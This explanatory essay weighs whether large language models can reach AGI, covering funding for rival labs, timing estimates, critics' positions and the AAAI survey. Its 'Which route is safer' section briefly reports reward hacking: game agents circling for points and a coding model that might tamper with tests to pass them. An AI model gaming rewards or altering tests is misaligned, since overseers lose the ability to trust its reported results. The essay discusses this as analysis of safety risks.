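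Investors now fund alternatives on a larger scale than when Chollet made his charge. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the project starts with fundamental research and will not quickly produce revenue. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion. World Labs (2026) announced $1 billion in funding in February, and had already raised about $230 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). Transformer reports on two smaller companies, Odyssey and Unreasonable Labs.

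| Company | What it is building | Latest funding | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Systems that learn by trial and error, without human data | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | World models based on JEPA | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the investment |
| World Labs | World models that generate 3D environments | $1 billion | About $5 billion, reportedly |
| Odyssey | General-purpose world models | $310 million | $1.45 billion |
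| Unreasonable Labs | LLMs combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | – |

In September, another world-model company, Emulate, was in talks to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Not all of this money is going into attempts at AGI. World Labs sells a tool for making 3D worlds, and LeBrun himself predicted that every company would soon call itself a world-model company to attract investors.

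Much more money goes to LLMs than to the alternatives. Belova and colleagues give 10 gigawatts as the target for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. If Stargate ran at that level all year and paid five cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $4.4 billion, more than the $3.1 billion that Ineffable, AMI Labs and World Labs raised in total in their latest rounds. But most of the electricity would probably go to answering customers' requests, which bring in revenue and, by an estimate Belova and colleagues cite, take 80–90% of AI computing power. If that share held for Stargate, $0.4–0.9 billion of its bill would go to training and research, the part that competes most directly with research on alternatives.

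The gap in computation is even wider. Greenblatt expected frontier LLM training runs to reach about 10²⁷ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as the largest RoboJEPA run used.

The rivals are short of people too. In March, AMI Labs had about a dozen researchers and planned to have 50 within six months, according to IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Ineffable hired from Google DeepMind and the AI company InstaDeep. Talent moves in both directions, and several people now leading the search for alternatives previously built LLMs. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, Silver had a central role in Google's Gemini models, and Jerry Tworek worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving to found Core Automation and pursue continual learning.

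LLM companies also fund some of the alternatives. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind announced plans in 2025 for large generative world models, and OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to study new architectures. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, sees a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

Leading laboratories still have commercial incentives to favour LLMs. Alexander thinks they won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling works, and Chollet makes a similar complaint. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, gave a practical reason for this caution. If each customer's copy of a model learned on the job, the customer would have to start again whenever the developer released a better model, which now happens every few months.

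A critic can argue for moving some money from LLMs to other approaches without showing that LLMs are a mistake. Suppose progress in each field depends on the logarithm of total spending, as in the log-linear pattern that Amodei described for reinforcement learning. Adding $1 billion to a field that has already spent $100 billion raises the base-10 logarithm by 0.004, while adding it to a field that has spent $1 billion raises it by 0.30, about 70 times as much. A small transfer could therefore help a neglected field a great deal while barely slowing LLMs. The example does not prove that the money should move, because a tenfold increase in spending might achieve far more for LLMs than for the alternative.

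### How long a new paradigm might take

If AGI does need a new idea as important as the transformer, Alexander estimates the wait for it using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has already lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Nine years had passed since the transformer appeared in 2017, so he gives a median wait of nine more years and a 25% chance of three years or less. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gives a median of 16 years and a 25% chance of five or less.

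A simple assumption produces these numbers. Let a be the time since the last great advance and T the unknown wait for the next. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between them, the fraction of the gap that has already passed, a/(a + T), is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The wait is longer than t exactly when this fraction is smaller than a/(a + t), so

P(wait longer than t) = a/(a + t)

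The probability that the advance has not yet come falls to ¾ at t = a/3 and to ½ at t = a. For a = 9, this means a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years (the first quartile) and a 50% chance that it comes within nine (the median).

Alexander's argument supports his main conclusion that even someone who is certain that LLMs will never become AGI should take seriously the possibility that their replacement will arrive by 2029. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 27 years and a 10% chance that it will exceed 81. The formula therefore counts equally against confidence that AGI is far away and confidence that it is close.

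The results also depend heavily on the starting date. Alexander's list of landmarks offers several:

| Last comparable advance | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

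LeCun wants to keep deep learning and replace LLMs, so 2017 is a reasonable date for his position. Marcus wants a larger change, which suggests 2010 or earlier. Choosing a date also takes hindsight, because an advance can look minor when it first appears. The next paradigm may already exist as a little-used method. If so, the remaining work is to recognize it and scale it up.

The formula also assumes that nothing is known about how long such gaps usually last. Suppose instead that advances arrive at random at a steady average rate, one every m years. The time already spent waiting then makes no difference, and

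P(wait longer than t) = e^(−t/m)

The gaps between Alexander's landmarks of 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024 average about 14 years. This gives a first quartile of four years, a median of ten and a third quartile of 20. If only the first three dates count as great advances, the average gap is 25 years, and the quartiles become seven, 17 and 35. A 25% chance within three to seven years is therefore roughly consistent with either assumption, but there are too few dates for a precise estimate.

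The estimate changes more if AGI needs more than one idea. Alexander's calculation covers only one. If AGI needs two, and researchers can find the second only after the first, a 14-year average gap puts the first quartile at nearly 14 years and the median at 24. His calculation also leaves out the time needed to develop the idea, which he expects to be short because the computers already exist. But a world model might need years of new video recordings, and a five-year delay like the transformer's would move his first quartile from three years to eight.

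He expects the growing number of AI researchers to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and thinks help from AI will make the wait shorter than Lindy's law suggests. But if Chollet is right that nearly all of these researchers work on variations of the same method, they will improve LLMs much faster than they produce a replacement.

Alexander also thinks that if scaling stops working, laboratories will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress will then continue at the old rate. His own list, however, contains a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning, during which much of the field turned to hand-written rules. Weak computers explain part of that gap, and laboratories no longer have that problem. But recovering within months also requires somebody to have already developed a suitable proposal, and Chollet says LLMs have displaced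 that work.

### Whether LLMs could invent their replacement

If LLMs are indirectly sufficient for AGI, meaning that they could invent the system that achieves it, then money spent on them also helps fund that system. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the research organization Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that scaling need not solve continual learning directly. An LLM "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher." He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks going outside the current paradigm will be too hard for LLMs. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

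Continual learning suits such a system fairly well, because software can test whether a model has kept its new skills and its old ones. The system could run thousands of these tests and learn from the scores. It might find something that works even if it is clumsy and expensive. However, a method that succeeds in a small model over an afternoon may fail in a large one over six months, and testing for that would be slow and expensive.

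Yuan Cao, who runs Unreasonable Labs, gives a reason for doubts like Marblestone's. He compares an LLM to "a very, very dense net" that always has some holes, however much data developers add. He thinks an LLM can recombine what it has learned but cannot produce truly new concepts, because its weights and design are fixed. His company says its system, which adds symbolic reasoning, designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When two journalists from Transformer gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had published on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that either system can invent a new concept.

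Combining existing methods may be enough to produce a successor to LLMs. The transformer's main innovation was to build the whole network around attention, which researchers had already added to older networks. If a successor needs a similar combination of published methods, Cao's objection does not rule out an LLM finding it. Fixed weights also do not prevent an LLM from designing and training a different network.

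Faster research is weaker evidence than it may appear. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes

0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64

of its original time, so research moves about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant programming would raise this only to 1.7, because the experiments and decisions would take as long as before. The proportion of code that AI writes therefore says little by itself about how soon a new paradigm will arrive.

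Amodei's estimate of a 15–20% overall speed-up is more relevant because it covers the whole process. At 20%, ten years of research would take a little over eight years, though the estimate dates from early 2026 and may not hold for later systems.

A larger effect would require feedback, with better models speeding up the research that produces still better models. Suppose an initial speed-up of 10% leads to a further gain r times as large, which leads to another gain r times as large as that, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

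10% × (1 + r + r² + …) = 10% / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the total is only 20%. If r is 1 or more, the gains keep adding up until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops them. A single measurement of a speed-up is not enough to tell which case holds. The rise in Amodei's estimate over the previous six months is not enough to determine r either, because people and additional computing power also improved the models. To estimate r, researchers would have to measure how much of each new model's improvement came from its predecessor's work, with spending held constant.

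### Which route is safer

Marblestone also thinks LLMs may be a safer route than systems that learn entirely from experience. Human writing reflects human values, and he argues that a model trained on a huge amount of it starts out "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". A system that learns only from rewards has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game learned to score by driving in circles and collecting points instead of finishing the race. The same kind of mistake would matter much more in a system that ran a hospital or a power grid. Marblestone believes the industry may have avoided a serious danger by commercializing LLMs first.

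One objection to Marblestone's argument is that LLM developers now use more and more reinforcement learning. A coding model rewarded whenever its program passes the tests may learn to tamper with the tests, whatever values it picked up from text. Human writing also contains plenty of fraud and cruelty, and a model can learn to describe honest behaviour without reliably behaving honestly. The argument is therefore weaker for the heavily rewarded systems that developers hope will become AGI than for language models trained with little reinforcement learning.

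His two arguments are also in tension. If an LLM invents a successor that learns entirely from experience, the successor may not inherit the values the LLM learned from human text. LLMs would then have led to the kind of system Marblestone considers more dangerous, probably sooner than people would have built it without them.

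## Do critics attack a view that anyone holds?

Critics of LLMs often sum up the view they oppose in a few words, such as "just scaling up LLMs". If nobody holds that view, refuting it is not evidence against what the companies are actually trying to do. A simple test is to restate the view as a claim that could be true or false, then look for a named person who made that claim around the time of the criticism.

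Most of the views that critics attack are versions of the claim that large language models are sufficient for AGI. The narrowest version is that a model trained only on text will become AGI if it is large enough. A broader version is that scaling up every part of the present recipe will be enough. That recipe is pretraining on text and other data, then reinforcement learning (RL), with tools and long prompts. The broadest version also allows for one or two missing ideas, such as a way for models to keep learning after release.

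### LeCun's widening target

In a 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, Yann LeCun said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". He had earlier described chatbots as trained on knowledge that is "purely text", so he is attacking the narrowest version of the view, that scaling up text-only models is enough. Dario Amodei, the obvious opponent, does not hold that version. He says his scaling hypothesis was never specifically about language models.

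LeCun also dismissed the idea of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two years, a period that ends in 2027. He named nobody, but here he was attacking a real forecast. The phrase is Amodei's, and in early 2026 Amodei gave roughly even odds of getting there in one to three years.

By December he was criticizing a broader view. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he rejects a path to superintelligence that combines bigger LLMs, more synthetic data, thousands of people to help with post-training, and "new tweaks on RL". This is close to current practice. Soon afterwards Amodei said that pretraining and RL "may just be enough", so someone does hold the view he was attacking, although Amodei was describing a possibility.

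According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun said in April 2026 that hundreds of billions of dollars had gone into an industry that was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence. His 2025 interview is evidence against this. He said then that most of the investment by Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and by companies like Microsoft and Google was for serving users, and that people would use Meta's infrastructure even if no new paradigm arrived within three years. A company can build a data centre because customers will pay for help with programming, whatever its managers think about AGI. LeCun's 2026 description fits OpenAI and Anthropic better, since their leaders talk openly about superintelligence.

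LeCun has first-hand knowledge of one group, the people Meta hired for its superintelligence project. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) reports that he described them as entirely focused on LLMs. This is evidence of what they worked on, but someone can work only on LLMs and still think AGI needs something else.

### Marcus and "pure scaling"

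Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, attacked the idea that more data and more chips would be enough for AGI. His best example of a believer is Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" De Freitas also mentioned making the models safer and more efficient, in a list that Marcus cuts short with "[etc]", but de Freitas still treated scale as the main thing left to do.

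The quotation was nearly three years old when Marcus used it, and his more recent examples are weaker. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, but he gave a date without a method, and Marcus says only that the forecast "seemed to flow from" the same premise. Marcus also cites a May 2024 talk by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as support for scaling, but expecting scale to bring further progress is different from expecting it to be enough for AGI.

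Marcus recalls that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Musk and LeCun all ridiculed his March 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall", but their ridicule doesn't show that they believed in pure scaling. LeCun proposed his alternative to generative models that same year, so he evidently thought both that Marcus was wrong about a wall and that the field needed a different design.

Marcus quotes the Stanford Natural Language Processing group, which described pure scaling as the "2023 strategy" of OpenAI and Anthropic. That description is closer in time, but it comes from an outside group and does not fit Amodei's seven-item list.

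By February 2025 the companies were already also scaling the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. Marcus acknowledged that this would help for a while on some kinds of problems, but thought it probably would not be enough. Although his headline was about a position that developers were leaving behind, his article also addressed the approach they were moving to.

### Sutton, Sutskever and Chollet

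Richard Sutton argues against the belief that a model trained to imitate people is a good starting point for one that learns from experience. Dwarkesh Patel defended that belief in their 2025 interview, so at least one person holds it. Sutton may have held it too, since he and David Silver accepted today's technology as a foundation in a paper that year.

Ilya Sutskever is hard to classify as a critic. He had already told Patel in March 2023 that AGI would quite likely take another form, so his doubts about further scaling in November 2025 were less of a turn against scaling than people might think.

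In 2024, Patel defended larger LLMs against François Chollet's criticism. After o3 succeeded on the ARC puzzles, Chollet narrowed his claim to pretraining. The narrower claim has better support, but it matters less to developers who had by then added RL. LeCun, by contrast, shifted his criticism towards what developers were actually doing.

| Critic | Text-only model, scaled | Present recipe, scaled | Present recipe plus one or two ideas |
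|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun (2025–26) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects if the LLM remains the core, but allows it as a component |
| Marcus (2025) | Rejects | Thinks it probably not enough | Leaves open, if the ideas are "genuinely new" |
| Sutton (2025) | Rejects | Rejects as a way to learn about the world | Rejects in the interview, allows in the paper with Silver |
| Sutskever (2025) | Doubts | Doubts | Leaves open |
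| Chollet (2024–25) | Rejects | Accepts that o3 adapted to new puzzles, but not that it was AGI | Leaves open, and favours adding program search |
| **Who holds the view** | No clear case, with de Freitas (2022) the nearest | Amodei, as a possibility; Brockman and Chen and colleagues, who think AGI is already here | Demis Hassabis, who gives about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas |

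All five reject or doubt the first view, which has no clear defender. The actual disagreement is about the other two columns, where the critics also disagree with one another. Quoting LeCun and Sutskever together as proof that "the experts have given up on LLMs" is misleading, because LeCun wants to replace the core of the system, while Sutskever may only want to improve how it learns.

### The AAAI survey

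A survey seems a better way to find out what researchers believe than a collection of quotations. Critics most often cite one that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 with a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). The survey covered 475 people, and 76% of those who answered the question thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

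Journalists then changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 respondents had doubts about scaling up large language models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made the same change in its headline, but the article itself referred to existing AI systems. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* said AAAI had asked whether neural networks alone would be enough.

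LLMs were among the current approaches in 2025, so anyone who thought that scaling up all of them would fail should also have thought that scaling up LLMs would fail. The Live Science version is harmless in that respect, but it leaves out that "current AI approaches" also covered reinforcement learning, symbolic programs and the world models that LeCun was building. The respondents were no more confident in scaling those up, so the result gives his alternative no support.

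The headlines also turned a claim about whether current approaches are enough into a claim about whether they are the right route. Live Science changed "unlikely to be enough" to a "dead end", and Gizmodo ran the headline *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, although its article kept the original wording about current approaches. A researcher who thought that LLMs plus one new idea would become AGI in 2028 could have answered "very unlikely" and still believed that LLMs were the best route.

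The 76% is also probably not a share of all 475 respondents, although Live Science and Gizmodo reported it that way. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which concerns systems with bodies. Nearly all the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are multiples of 1/160, which suggests that about 160 people answered its questions.

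If turnout on the AGI question was in the same range, the 76% represents between 110 and 200 people. According to Brooks's chapter, people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. With a turnout of one third, the share of doubters among all 475 could be anywhere from 25%, if nobody who skipped the question was a doubter, to 92%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but an ordinary margin of error doesn't account for differences between those who answered and those who didn't.

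Of the respondents, 67% were affiliated mainly with universities and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students, and more than half were in North America. People at the leading AI companies know about results that academics haven't seen, but they have a financial interest in believing that their approach will work. A survey of either group alone would be hard to interpret, and this survey cannot show how far the two groups' views differ.

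### How the survey has aged

AAAI's study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when "current approaches" meant models like GPT-4o and the first reasoning models. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems because their impressions are a year or two out of date. If he is right, many respondents were judging chatbots from 2023.

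Later results don't refute the 76% of respondents who had doubts about AGI. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not settle whether Astra is AGI. Developers also changed their methods while they scaled up, so nobody has tested what would have happened if they had only scaled up the approaches of early 2025. The survey is good evidence that respondents were sceptical at the time, but poor evidence about Astra, which none of them had seen.

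A second result has held up less well. In the chapter on reasoning, 61.8% of those who answered thought that a system with human-level reasoning would have to be at least 50% symbolic techniques, and 24.8% thought at least 75%. A few months after AAAI published this, Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Mathematical proof is only one kind of reasoning, though, and the percentages are hard to interpret. For example, when Astra writes a program and an ordinary interpreter runs it, it is not obvious whether the system is 5% or 95% symbolic.

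The panel had doubts about scaling but was not pessimistic about AI in general. In its chapter on embodied AI, it suggested that researchers might already have some or even most of the building blocks for a robot with human-level abilities, and it saw no intrinsic obstacle to building one.

### Other counts of expert opinion

For *The AI Apocalypse* (2023), IEEE Spectrum's editors collected 22 prominent experts' public statements on large language models, the likelihood of AGI and the risk of catastrophe, then used their own judgement to class each person's position as yes, no or maybe. The experts' opinions varied widely on whether GPT-4 was a step towards AGI. At one end of the range, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it was a clear sign that AGI was imminent, while at the other, Brooks thought the field was no closer than it had been 30 years earlier.

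The scorecard names the experts, which makes it easier to check than an anonymous survey, and the editors invited them to correct it. But the editors chose people who were already famous for their opinions, so the proportions are weak evidence of what the profession thinks. A "yes" could also cover very different beliefs. Someone may think GPT-4 was a step towards AGI because larger versions would get there, or because it would help to fund and build a successor.

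The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey defined AGI precisely, but its dates don't show which kind of system experts expect to arrive first. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 from a much larger LLM gives the same answer as one who expects it in 2050 from a descendant of JEPA. A more useful survey would ask how likely it is that the first system to meet the definition will contain a network pretrained on human text, and then how likely it is that this network will plan the system's actions. LeCun could give a fairly high probability for the first and a very low one for the second.

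### Do defenders misdescribe the critics?

LeCun thinks that LLMs are useful and that human-level AI is possible, but his style makes him easy to caricature. A listener could conclude otherwise from his lecture at Brown, which he opened with "AI sucks". In the 2025 interview, he called LLMs very useful and said it was amazing what people could do with them. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they are becoming "really good at generating code". At Brown he said that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

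To answer him, a defender therefore has to show that LLMs can do something he says they can't, such as plan in an unfamiliar situation by predicting the results of their actions. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is relevant for that reason. He already accepts that Astra is useful to programmers, so pointing this out doesn't answer him.

Marcus has a stronger complaint about his opponents. In his 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall", he argued that better word prediction did not measure real comprehension, and that scaling laws were observed regularities that might not hold forever. LeCun replied that AI was not hitting a wall, and neither were cars with AI-powered driving assistance. With this joke, LeCun was answering the claim that progress had stopped, which is much stronger than Marcus's two points. But Marcus caused some of the confusion himself by choosing that title.

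### How both sides can move the target

Suppose a company announces an AGI in 2031 that combines a language model with a separate world model trained on video and a new kind of memory. Both sides could conclude that they had been right. Defenders of LLMs could call the system the latest LLM, since it grew out of one, while critics could cite the two large additions as proof that LLMs had failed.

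When the host of the Big Technology Podcast asked LeCun about AI that could question what everyone believes, he answered that such a system "will not be LLMs" but might use an LLM as one component. He compared the LLM to Broca's area, a small brain region involved in producing speech. His position is coherent if the LLM only puts finished thoughts into words. But without a way to check that, he could dismiss any successful system that contains an LLM.

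LeCun's preferred design has already produced a borderline case. According to a paper summary reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, researchers connected V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, to a large language model so that it could answer questions about videos. They reported leading results for a system of about 8 billion parameters. If a much larger version became AGI, LeCun and a defender of LLMs could disagree about whether the world model or the LLM was responsible.

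Defenders have even more freedom to choose a definition, because people already use "LLM" for systems as different as GPT-3 and robot controllers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Brooks's chapter cites, compare using the word "AI" to speaking a language in which "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, rockets and container ships. Few statements about vehicles would be true of all of them. "LLM" is becoming similarly broad, so a defender can always find a meaning of the term under which LLMs succeeded.

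Replacing "LLM" with "current methods" doesn't help much. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) defined current methods as techniques that people already knew, with no "qualitatively new ideas". The fixed date helps, but the definition leaves open how new an idea has to be. Transformers and reinforcement learning both existed in 2019, so people could disagree about whether o3 is a combination of known methods or whether training a model to reason at length is a qualitatively new idea.

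### A wording that would settle it

A better statement would name the part that does the planning and list the permitted additions in advance:

> By [date], a system will meet [a named definition of AGI]. A network pretrained mainly to predict tokens will choose the system's actions. The only additions will be more data, reinforcement learning, general-purpose tools and stored notes.

People who think the present recipe is enough should accept this statement as it stands. Hassabis's position would require the last sentence to allow up to two additions that are not on the list. LeCun would say that something other than a token predictor will choose the actions. Each person can assign a probability to each version.

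Under the second sentence, critics can't dismiss a system just because it has another component, and defenders can't claim credit for one in which the LLM only produces the language. The list keeps defenders from adding whatever proves necessary and calling it part of the original plan. In the imaginary AGI of 2031, if the language model chose the actions, the world model and the new memory would count as two additions. The present recipe would have failed on its own but succeeded with two more ideas.

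The same method gives a sensible result for a past dispute. Suppose that in early 2024 Chollet and a defender had listed what they would allow for the narrower goal of solving the first ARC puzzles, and that the list included larger models but not RL that trained a model to reason at length. When o3 passed 85% that December, they would have had to agree that a language model with this RL added was enough to solve the puzzles, though size alone had not been.

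Some systems would still be hard to classify. World Action Planner, the robot system that pairs a vision-language model with a world model, uses both to choose an action. The two sides could settle most such cases by classifying a dozen existing systems together before making any forecasts. If they couldn't agree, they would at least know that they disagreed about what "LLM" means before either side claimed to have won.
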